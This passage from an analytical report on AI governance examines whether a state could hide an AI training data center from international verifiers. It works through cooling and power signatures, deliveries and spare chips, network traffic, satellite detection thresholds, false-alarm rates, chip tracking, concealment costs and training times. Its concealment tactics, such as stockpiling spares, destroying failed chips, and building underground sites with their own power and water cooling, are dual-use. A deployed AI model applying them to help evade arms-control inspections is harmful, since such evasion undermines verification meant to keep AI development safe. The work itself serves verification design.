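A tip therefore needs checking, but a tip about a large data center is much easier to check than a rumour about research. If an informant said a factory hid a data center, the verifier could look for 100 MW of cooling and a matching power supply. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes a similar process for nuclear inspections, in which national intelligence agencies pass tips to international inspectors, who combine them with their own information to identify a suspect site and then investigate it.

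### Racks, spare parts and failed chips

Deliveries are busiest while the operator is equipping the site. A site with 100 MW of IT power would hold 67,000 H100s, which would fill about 320 trucks at 26 pallets per truck. Newer racks use more than 100 kW each, so the same site would need fewer than 1,000 racks, or under 100 loads at ten racks per truck. A busy warehouse can receive that many trucks in a few days, so a satellite image of the loading bay would reveal very little. The drivers, installers and equipment suppliers would know more.

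After that, deliveries drop sharply. At the rate of interruptions in Meta's Llama 3 training run, a site with 67,000 chips would lose about 11,600 chips a year if every interruption ruined one. If only one in ten did, it would lose about 1,160 a year, or 22 a week, which would fit in a van. Fans, pumps, filters and optical links also wear out, but they are ordinary industrial goods.

Returning failed chips to the manufacturer could reveal that the site exists, and buying replacements could leave a trace in chip ownership records. The state could avoid both by stocking spares from the start. Replacing five years of losses at the lower failure rate would take about 5,800 spares, or 9% of the original number of chips. If the state also destroyed the failed chips on site, there would be almost nothing to track.

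The staff would be hard to notice from above. Seventy people working in shifts might park 30 cars outside during the day, which is normal for a small factory.

### Would network traffic betray it?

A training center handles enormous amounts of data, but almost all of it moves between chips inside the building, and little has to come in from outside. At about 4 bytes per token (a word or part of a word), a training text of 30 trillion tokens takes up 120 terabytes (TB), which fits on four 30 TB hard disks. A finished model with a trillion parameters, stored at 2 bytes each, takes up 2 TB. A courier could bring the text in a briefcase and leave with the model on one disk.

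Sending the text over a connection of 1 gigabit per second would take 11 days, so the briefcase would be faster and harder to detect. Video needs more space, but a million hours at 1 gigabyte an hour would still fit on 34 disks. Some training has the model search the web or use online services, which an isolated site would have to copy or do without. Otherwise, a site that only trains models needs no large data link, so the absence of one is not evidence against a hidden data center.

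Serving users is different because millions of separate connections would lead to one service, and its users would know it existed. The volume of traffic would be small, though. If ten million people each exchanged 10,000 tokens a day with a model, the text would average 37 megabits per second, about as much as streaming a few high-definition films at once. A state could pass the traffic through a declared data center, which would hide the destination from users but leave a steady flow between the two sites. If only a few hundred officials used the model, there would be hardly any traffic to notice.

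Training a model jointly with other sites needs the most network traffic. If two sites exchanged 2 TB of updates every ten seconds, each would have to send 1.6 terabits per second. Newer methods let each site train alone for longer between exchanges. Exchanging updates 500 times less often would cut the average to 3.2 gigabits per second, which an ordinary business fibre link can carry. The traffic would also run over the state's own cables, where a foreign verifier could see it only by intercepting it.

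Spreading the work over many tiny sites would involve more people who could reveal it. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) considers a network of nodes each too small to require registration under MIRI's proposed agreement. The operator could disguise the network traffic, but technicians would have to visit tens of thousands of nodes to set them up and maintain them. MIRI concludes that the operator could never guarantee that all the technicians would stay silent. MIRI has an interest in showing that its agreement would work, but the arithmetic supports its conclusion. If 5,000 technicians had to keep the secret for five years, the chance of a leak would be 10% even at Grimes's lowest rate, and a leak would be almost certain at the FBI rate.

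## What is the smallest site that outsiders could reliably find?

A smaller covert facility needs less power and cooling, and fewer people know about it, so outsiders will probably miss it below some size. The most specific published estimate of that size is about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100 equivalents, for a site that nobody has tried to hide. No published test gives a figure for a site that someone is actively hiding.

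### Where the 10 MW figure comes from

Koopmanschap and Barten base their estimate mainly on cooling equipment, which they consider the key difference between data centers and other buildings. They compare sites of three sizes, using 1 kW per H100e. The last column gives estimates that Pilz and Heim made in 2023.

| Site | Usual cooling equipment | How common it is in the United States | Data centers this size or larger worldwide |
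| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 H100e, 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 3% of commercial buildings up to 18,500 m² have a cooling tower | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 H100e, 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on the ground or roof | 3% of commercial buildings have central chillers | Somewhere in between |
| 100 H100e, 0.1 MW | Two to six air-conditioning units | 43% of commercial buildings have similar units | 10,000 to 30,000 |

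Cooling towers and large water-cooled chillers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. The towers at a 10 MW site stand on the ground in tall rows, which is unusual for a small building. The cooling equipment at the two smaller sites could belong to many ordinary buildings.

The argument depends on the size of the cooling towers as well as their presence. The United States has almost 6 million commercial buildings, nearly all under 18,500 square metres, so the 3% with cooling towers number more than 150,000. Most of their towers are much smaller than a 10 MW site needs, but software searching for any cooling tower beside a small building would produce a very long list.

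An operator can also avoid cooling towers by using air-cooled chillers, as Colossus 2 does. A 10 MW site would need only six or seven chillers of that size, and a factory could easily have that many.

The estimate is also more reliable in megawatts than in H100e, because satellites detect cooling equipment, not computing capacity. 10 MW of IT power supports 12,000 H100e at the Colossus 2 rate, but about 29,000 with the hardware that Epoch AI expects at Microsoft's Narvik site. If the smallest findable site stays at 10 MW, the computing capacity that can go unnoticed grows with every generation of chips.

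Koopmanschap and Barten rate satellites, aircraft and power monitoring as only partly effective at finding a 100,000 H100e site that the state conceals, and ineffective at finding a concealed site of 10,000 H100e. They therefore say that nobody can rule out hidden sites in that range.

### The test behind the estimate

The experimental support comes from a program Joshua Clymer released in 2025 to recognise data centers in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found every site in the sample above 10 MW and none below. Only four sites were below 10 MW, with capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW, and one of the smallest was a university cluster.

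The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program might have been able to find sites smaller than 10 MW, such as ones of 4 or 5 MW. Four misses are also too few to show that it always misses small sites. A program that could find half of all small sites would still miss four in a row one time in 16.

How much the successes prove depends on how many larger sites Clymer tested, which Koopmanschap and Barten do not report. If a program finds all of n sites, the highest miss rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is

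highest plausible miss rate = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>

If a detection method found every site in a test of 10, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate would still be 26%. The limit falls to 10% with 30 sites and 3% with 100. A perfect score on a small sample would therefore leave a real chance of missing a covert facility.

The test shows that software can recognise undisguised data centers above 10 MW. It is much weaker evidence about blind search, because Koopmanschap and Barten also don't report a false-alarm rate, meaning the share of other buildings that the program mistook for data centers. That rate matters because a program could find every data center by labelling every building as one.

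### How false alarms add up

Pilz and Heim estimated that there are 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW. Suppose a verifier searches all of them, along with a million large buildings that are not data centers, a number chosen for illustration. The table also assumes that the verifier finds every real data center.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Share of flagged buildings that are data centers |
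| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 10,000 | 3% to 12% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 25% to 57% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 77% to 93% |

A program with a 1% false-alarm rate would look excellent in a test with equal numbers of data centers and other buildings, because 99% of the buildings it flagged would be data centers. In the real search, at most 12% would be. *Prior-matched evaluation of operational Earth-observation classifiers* (2026) describes this problem in a program that detects underwater waves in radar images. Its developers trained it on equal numbers of images with and without waves before they knew how rare the waves were, and kept that balance in later versions. They eventually prioritized reducing false alarms because people had to check each one.

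A verifier could exclude the declared data centers, but the false alarms would remain. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a covert facility would be one of about 1,000 flagged places. Pilz and Heim's figures are also probably too low, because they omit many companies' private data centers and many data centers in China. If the agreement required states to declare only AI data centers, the verifier would have to check the ordinary ones too.

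A major power could still check every flagged place. If each one took an analyst half an hour, 20 analysts could check 10,000 in about six weeks. But it would have to narrow the list a great deal before requesting inspections, because an agreement might allow only a few each year.

Searching for 1 MW sites would be much harder. The verifier would have to include smaller buildings, and if that raised the number of candidates to 10 million, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce 10,000 false alarms. The rate would probably also rise, because cooling equipment at 1 MW sites is less distinctive.

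### Combining methods

A verifier can reduce false alarms by checking different kinds of evidence. Suppose there are three methods, each with a 90% chance of flagging a covert facility. Ordinary images wrongly flag 1% of other buildings, night-time thermal images 5%, and maps of substations and power lines 5%. If the methods make their mistakes independently, the results for a million buildings depend on how many methods have to agree:

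| The verifier investigates a building if | Chance of flagging a covert facility | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All three methods flag it | 73% | 25 |
| At least two flag it | 97% | 3,450 |
| At least one flags it | 99.9% | About 107,000 |

Requiring two methods to agree finds more sites here than any single method and produces fewer false alarms. The verifier could then use sharper images to shorten the list of candidate sites.

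The improvement from combining methods depends on their failing independently. Koopmanschap and Barten describe satellite images and power monitoring as independent, since a building that looks ordinary may still use an unusual amount of electricity. But both methods work less well on smaller sites, and an underground data center with deep-water cooling and its own power plant can defeat both. It would have no visible building and few warm surfaces, and it would draw no power from the public grid.

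Suppose there is a 20% chance that the state has built a site that all three methods miss, and that otherwise each method misses 10% of the time. Each method then misses the site 28% of the time overall. If the failures were independent, all three would miss it only about 2% of the time. Because the methods share a blind spot, all three miss it about 20% of the time, and adding more methods with the same blind spot would not reduce that figure. Combining sensors with human sources could help because an informant could reveal a site that sensors miss, though small sites have fewer potential informants.

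### How many chips are unaccounted for?

Counting chips instead of buildings is another way to estimate what a state could hide. Koopmanschap and Barten start with Epoch AI's total of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI identified the companies that own 15.7 million of them. It attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to smaller known companies and unknown owners.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The limit is very loose, because a million H100e would need about 850 MW of IT power at the Colossus 2 rate, and a site that large would be extremely hard to hide.

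It may not be an upper limit, since knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. A state could move chips from a known company into a covert facility without changing the ownership figures, especially if it controlled the company.

Smuggling makes the records less reliable. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e had reached China in violation of American export controls by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, or roughly a third of China's total. Indictments and investigative reporting point to nearly 300,000, so more than half of the median is inferred from smuggling that nobody detected. Many of these chips may be in ordinary commercial data centers, so the number missing from the records may be larger than the number a state has hidden.

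### A model of a covert project

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a 2026 scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes an agreement between the United States and China to slow AI development. The group estimates that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing capacity to a covert project without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. It gives this range an 80% chance of containing the true figure. The estimate assumes that China begins diverting chips a year before the agreement and that both countries carry out their plans competently.

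In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, so the range is 200,000 to 2.8 million. The median is about 1.5 million, before allowing for the chance that the United States finds the project later. "Unambiguous evidence" is also a high standard. The United States might have strong suspicions well before it had proof, and an agreement could let it demand an inspection based on those suspicions.

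Other descriptions of the plan give similar figures. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the scenario, says the two countries could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise an interview in which Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, estimates that about 99% of AI computing capacity is in large data centers that states could declare. These figures come from the same group, so they do not independently confirm the model. The group also says that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that the uncertainty is substantial.

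The model estimates the total amount of hidden computing, while Koopmanschap and Barten estimate the size of a single site. Converting chips into power makes the two estimates comparable. At the Narvik rate of 0.35 kW per H100e, 1.5 million H100e would need about 525 MW of IT power. Hiding them would take 53 sites of 10 MW each.

Using that many sites would make each one harder to find but give the verifier more chances to find one. If each site had an independent 5% chance of discovery in a year, the verifier would have a 93% chance of finding at least one. One discovery could also lead to others if the sites shared suppliers, staff or a design. The state would be less likely to be caught if it hid fewer chips. At the bottom of the model's range, 200,000 H100e would need only seven 10 MW sites, and at the same 5% rate the verifier would have a 30% chance of finding at least one in a year.

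### Should a verifier look for buildings or track chips?

Researchers disagree about how much an agreement should rely on finding hidden sites. Wasil et al. and Harack et al. both propose satellite images, aerial surveillance, power monitoring and other methods. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing without other countries' cooperation. An earlier study, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), says most data centers are easy to identify from above, but warns that some might be underground or inside other industrial sites.

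In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart argue that a state which already had the chips could probably hide clusters of 5,000 H100s. Each cluster would draw about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes. If 20 such clusters trained one model together, they would have 100,000 H100s in total without any single site being that large. Scher and Thiergart prefer to rely mainly on tracking the chips.

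Their other arguments are practical. Searching for data centers would turn up many that have no AI chips, and some of those run classified government networks that a state would not want inspectors to see. But fewer than 20 factories make AI chips, so a verifier could count the chips as they leave.

Chip tracking cannot account for chips that disappeared before it began, so the verifier would still have to search for those. The search would not have to be finished at once, and chips that failed would be difficult to replace. Tracking also needs cooperation from the countries that make chips. If China made its own and refused to let inspectors into its factories, foreign governments would have to rely much more on finding the data centers themselves.

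Detection would matter even more without an agreement. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed strategy, a major power would deter rivals from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage their projects with cyberattacks or even strikes on data centers. The threat works only against projects the power can find, and a false alarm could lead it to attack an innocent site. Critics argue that a rival's progress is harder to observe than the strategy's supporters assume. Under an agreement, inspectors can visit a site they wrongly suspect and correct the mistake, so many more false alarms are tolerable.

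### How the findable size compares with proposed limits

Koopmanschap and Barten list the limits in several proposals. Some cap a cluster's speed in operations per second. An H100 chip can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, so dividing by that number gives the limit in chips. In the table below, a "ban" prohibits clusters above the limit, while "regulation" requires them to be licensed or monitored. The last column applies the 10 MW estimate and assumes that nobody has hidden the site.

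| Proposed limit | H100s | Approximate power | Could outsiders find a site this size? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second (ban) | 100,000 | 100 MW | Yes |
| 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second (ban) | 10,000 | 10 MW | Probably |
| 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second (regulation) | 1,000 | 1 MW | Probably not |
| 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second (regulation) | 100 | 0.1 MW | No |
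| 16 H100s (regulation) | 16 | 0.02 MW | No |

The strictest limit is 16 H100s, which fit in two servers, or half a rack. No satellite or substation meter could distinguish them from other equipment in an office building. An agreement with this limit would have to rely on chip records, informants and inspections.

Other limits apply to the total number of operations in a training run, so a small site can break them by running longer. By Parshall's figures, a run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations takes 20,000 H100s two years. A 10 MW site with 10,000 H100s would therefore need four years. With the newest hardware, 10 MW could support the equivalent of 29,000 H100s, which would need about 17 months. If an agreement banned only runs of that size, a verifier who could find every 10 MW site would probably have time to respond.

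Lower limits leave much less time. One proposal bans training runs of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and two others would regulate them. A run of that size would take 10,000 H100s about 15 days and 1,000 H100s about five months. The lowest proposed ban on total training computation starts at 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which would take five months on 100 H100s, few enough to fit in one container. The same proposal bans post-training (further training of an existing model) above 10<sup>23</sup> operations, a limit those 100 chips could reach in about 15 days.

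The limits may also have to fall over time. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability to about a third each year. At that rate, a model that needs a 90 MW site today would need only a 10 MW site in two years, even with the same chips. An agreement that restricted AI research could slow this trend, but the verifier would then have to check that restriction too.

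What counts as reliable detection is partly a political choice. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). Seismometers could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so each government had to decide how much uncertainty to accept. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests. Negotiators of an AI agreement could similarly choose a limit that outsiders can check, or set a lower one and accept more inspections.

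They would also have to decide how quickly the verifier must find a violation. Daley writes that discovering a banned run after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". For a 15-day run, the verifier would have to find the site before training began, while workers were still building or equipping it.

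## What does concealment cost in money, time and computing power?

A state that kept a data center secret would pay more for it and get less computing power from it. Nobody appears to have published a budget for such a site, so the estimates here combine figures for ordinary data centers with labelled assumptions.

### Building, power and cooling

Epoch AI estimates that construction and IT equipment for OpenAI's Abilene campus cost $32 billion, or about $39 million for each of its 824 MW of IT power. The rate at Google's Omaha site is similar, and at that rate 100 MW would cost $3.8 billion. Assuming IT equipment makes up three quarters of that total, it would cost $2.85 billion, and the building, cooling and electrical equipment would cost $950 million.

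The bunker developer estimates that hardened underground space costs twice as much as a surface building. This is the only published figure for the cost of hiding the building. Excavation would be a small part of the extra cost. Removing 720,000 cubic metres of rock, the volume in Lefdal's layout for 100 MW, would cost $72 million to $216 million at an assumed $100 to $300 per cubic metre.

A 150 MW gas plant would add $300 million at an assumed $2 million per megawatt. With gas at an assumed 20 to 40 cents per cubic metre, fuel would cost about $57 to $115 per megawatt-hour. Grid electricity at $50 would be cheaper, but electricity is a minor expense at an AI data center either way.

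Less efficient cooling matters even less. According to Epoch AI, a data center usually draws 20% to 50% more power than its IT equipment alone. For a site with 100 MW of IT equipment, going from 20% to 50% would add 30 MW, which would cost $13 million a year at $50 per megawatt-hour. Some hidden sites might cool more efficiently than open ones. Teague and colleagues report that Microsoft's first underwater test used 3% of its power for cooling, while air-cooled data centers on land have historically used about 25% to 40%.

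### Time, repairs and older chips

Data centers built openly vary a lot in construction time. Abilene's schedule was about two years, but xAI reportedly built its first Colossus cluster in 122 days after being told it would take two years. Linford (2026), in *China built an AI campus's first phase*, summarises a SemiAnalysis visit to a wind-powered campus in Inner Mongolia, where the developer finished the first 120 MW within a year. A secret project would probably be slower because it could use fewer contractors and suppliers. The comparison below assumes a delay of 6 to 12 months, which is a guess.

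Epoch AI finds that even data centers that aren't hidden typically use an average of only 60% to 80% of their power capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. A covert facility with few technicians would probably be near the bottom of that range, since faults would wait longer for repair. The loss would be greatest on the seabed, where nobody can reach the equipment.

Concealment can leave a data center with outdated chips and make chips more expensive to buy. Teague and colleagues say a new generation of GPUs arrives every 12 to 18 months, so a site that could not replace its hardware for three years would fall at least two generations behind. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, describes a smuggler's $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 H100s, or $50,000 per chip. At Abilene, dividing three quarters of the $32 billion by 1.019 million H100e gives about $24,000 per H100e.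 Part of the difference arises because Abilene's chips are newer and provide more computing for the money.

Finally, concealment limits a site's size, and money does little to remove that limit, because every extra megawatt makes the site easier to find. Epoch AI says the computing used to train the leading models has been growing about fivefold a year. It estimates that xAI trained Grok 4, released in 2025, on about 100,000 H100e, and projects that the largest training run two years later would need 2.5 million. A hidden site that could have trained Grok 4 would then have only 4% of the chips needed for the largest run.

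### An open and a concealed 100 MW site over three years

The table compares three versions of a site with 100 MW of IT power over the three years from the start of construction. The open site and the low case use recent chips that need 0.85 kW per H100e, the same rate as Colossus 2. In the high case, the state can get only old H100s at the smuggler's price, and spends 20% more on spares and networking. An H100e-year is the computing one H100e does in a year.

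| | Open | Concealed, low case | Concealed, high case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Building, cooling and power supply | $0.95 billion | $1.43 billion | $2.85 billion |
| Chips and other IT equipment | $2.85 billion | $3.14 billion | $4.02 billion |
| Electricity and site staff | $0.1 billion | $0.1 billion | $0.1 billion |
| **Total cost** | **$3.9 billion** | **$4.7 billion** | **$7.0 billion** |
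| Computing installed | 118,000 H100e | 118,000 H100e | 67,000 H100e |
| Time to build | 12 months | 18 months | 24 months |
| Time in operation | 24 months | 18 months | 12 months |
| Share of that time spent computing | 80% | 70% | 60% |
| **Useful computing, in H100e-years** | **189,000** | **124,000** | **40,000** |
| Cost per H100e-year | $21,000 | $38,000 | $173,000 |

The penalties are assumptions, apart from the chip price and the 60% to 80% range. The low case adds 50% to the cost of the building and 10% to the IT budget for spares. The high case triples the cost of the building to cover hardened space, a power plant, cooling-water tunnels and overruns. Electricity costs $50 per megawatt-hour at the open site, $75 in the low case and $100 in the high case, but the total electricity bill is about the same in all three because the concealed sites run for less time. These figures exclude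 researchers' salaries.

In the low case, the state pays a fifth more than for an open site and gets a third less computing. In the high case, it pays 1.8 times as much for about a fifth of the computing. Delay and old chips cause most of the loss in computing. With recent chips, the high case would deliver 71,000 H100e-years instead of 40,000, and with a 12-month build it would deliver 80,000.

A state that already had a suitable data center could avoid most of this expense, delay and lost computing power by leaving the center off its declaration. It would have paid the usual price and finished on the usual schedule, and its main losses would come from ageing chips and slower repairs.

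### Would the extra cost deter a state?

Doubling the cost of the building would add only 25% to the $3.8 billion price of a 100 MW site. Multiplying it by ten would bring the total to about $12.4 billion, less than 40% of what companies are spending on Abilene alone. A rich state that considered secret AI development vital to its security could afford that. A poor state might not be able to, but it might also be unable to afford the chips.

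The premium could be even smaller in China. Linford reports that the Inner Mongolian campus cost about a fifth as much as an American one. The chips almost certainly weren't that cheap, so the saving probably applies to the building, power and cooling. At a fifth of the American price, those would cost $190 million for a 100 MW site. The state could spend five times that on a hidden site before it reached what an American developer pays for the same parts of an unhidden one.

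The supply of chips could constrain a state more than money would. If an agreement limited new chips, the state couldn't use those in a covert facility for its open projects, where they would work sooner and more reliably. A covert facility with 118,000 H100e would take up about 6% of the AI computing capacity that China had at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. Losing that capacity elsewhere would be a significant sacrifice, but it probably wouldn't stop a determined government.

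### What could a 10 MW site train?

A site of about 10 MW is more likely to escape notice, and it would cost roughly a tenth as much. How long it would take to train a model depends on the size of the training run:

training time = operations ÷ (number of chips × 10<sup>15</sup> × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that chips achieve in practice. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s perform 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second, so a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations takes 25 million seconds, or about 290 days. Parshall's figures give about half that time because they imply a utilisation of around 80%. If the chips were also idle for 20% to 40% of the time, the 290-day run would take 360 to 480 days.

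The table assumes 40% utilisation and no idle time. The middle column shows a 10 MW site with the newest hardware.

| Training run, in operations | 10,000 H100s | 29,000 H100e | 100,000 H100e |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | 29 days | 10 days | 3 days |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | 290 days | 100 days | 29 days |
| 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> (Grok 4) | 4 years | 16 months | 5 months |
| 1.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 12 years | 4 years | 14 months |

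On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 had used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Those models included some of the most capable in the world at the time. Until then, 10<sup>26</sup> had seemed a reasonable dividing line between the most capable models and the rest, and both California and New York use it in their AI laws. A 10 MW site would therefore need less than ten months with old chips, or about three with the newest, to perform as many operations as any one of those Claude models used.

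Kaplan attributes this to better algorithms, which he says have contributed more than computing to recent gains in capability. According to a Chinese account of the post, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he also thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a single run. Anthropic has recommended since June that regulators lower the threshold to 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which would take 10,000 H100s only a month.

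*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying computing, and noted that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. Vladimir Nesov replied that the word "most" doesn't rule out that the strongest models used more. Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5, one of the year's strongest models, took about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which would take 10,000 H100s more than two years. For the larger model that Anthropic plans to begin training in January 2027, Nesov guesses 1.5 × 10<sup>27</sup>. But Nesov estimates that methods developed since Fable 5 have cut the computing needed to about a third of what it was, so a developer who had those methods could match Fable 5 with about 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

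A covert project might not have the most efficient training methods. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, believes the company trains its models more efficiently than its competitors do. If a covert project needed three times as many operations to reach the same result, a 290-day training run would take almost two and a half years.

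If the state already had a good base model, however, it could use the hidden site for reinforcement learning alone. 机器之心 lists three Claude Sonnet models from 2024 and 2025 that were equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training but scored 130, 133 and 140.5 on Anthropic's capability index. Much of that improvement presumably came from later training, which a small site could also do. However, Anthropic uses thousands of training tasks, and a covert project would have to build its own.

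### Would a covert project fall behind?

The opposing argument comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* scenario. In one branch, a covert project has about 500,000 H100 equivalents, which is less than the group's median estimate of what China could divert and 0.25% of the world's total of about 200 million. Roughly half of that total goes to AI research, so the covert project has about 0.5% as much computing power as all the open research. Since computing power is a key driver of progress, the group expects the project to advance slowly.

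The same 500,000 H100e seem much more powerful when compared with Kaplan's figure. At 40% utilisation, they could complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in six days. They would need 175 to 425 MW of IT power, which makes this a much larger project than a single 10 MW site. Even with the newest hardware, a 10 MW site would hold about 0.015% of the scenario's computing.

Both calculations are sound. The AI Futures Project asks whether a covert project could overtake open developers who have hundreds of times as much computing power, while Kaplan's figure helps to show whether a covert project could reach a fixed level of capability, such as that of a 2026 Claude model. A small covert project would probably stay behind if an agreement let open development continue slowly, but it could pass everyone else, even if it progressed slowly, if the agreement froze development or dismantled most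 of the world's AI chips.

### Research computing and other people's algorithms

The views also differ on how much computing goes into a model before its final training run. Kaplan's figure covers the training of each released model, but not the experiments Anthropic ran to learn how to train it. Even so, Kaplan considers computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A developer with a million H100e could complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about three days, using less than 1% of its capacity for the year. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Dean and Larsen, who also worked on the *AI 2040* scenario, give an invented example of how a company might report its computing. It assigns 66% of the total to research on new capabilities.

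If new methods come mainly from large experiments, the operators of a 10 MW site could copy earlier models but would struggle to invent better ones. Commenters on the AI Futures Project's announcement of the scenario disagree about whether progress needs such experiments. One thinks that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on computing at scale, but offers no data. Another expects researchers to discover an algorithm so efficient that it could make an AI superhumanly capable on modest hardware. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and discovering one would undermine any agreement that relies on finding large data centers.

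A covert project would need far fewer experiments if it could use other people's results. The agreement in *AI 2040* makes this easy by requiring all AI research to be public. backslashN points out that publishing seemed safe only because inspectors would be monitoring every cluster large enough to exploit the new methods. That assumption fails if 10 MW is enough to exploit them. To limit the problem, the AI Futures Project has the agreement hold back new algorithms and has open developers improve their models mainly by adding hardware, which a covert project cannot copy.

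How well that works depends on how tightly the agreement restricts algorithmic research. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better methods reduce the computing needed by two-thirds each year. If that continued, a covert project with access to those methods could match today's 290-day run on the same 10,000 H100s in 97 days after one year and 32 days after two. If progress stopped, the run would still take 290 days, giving the verifier more time to find the site.
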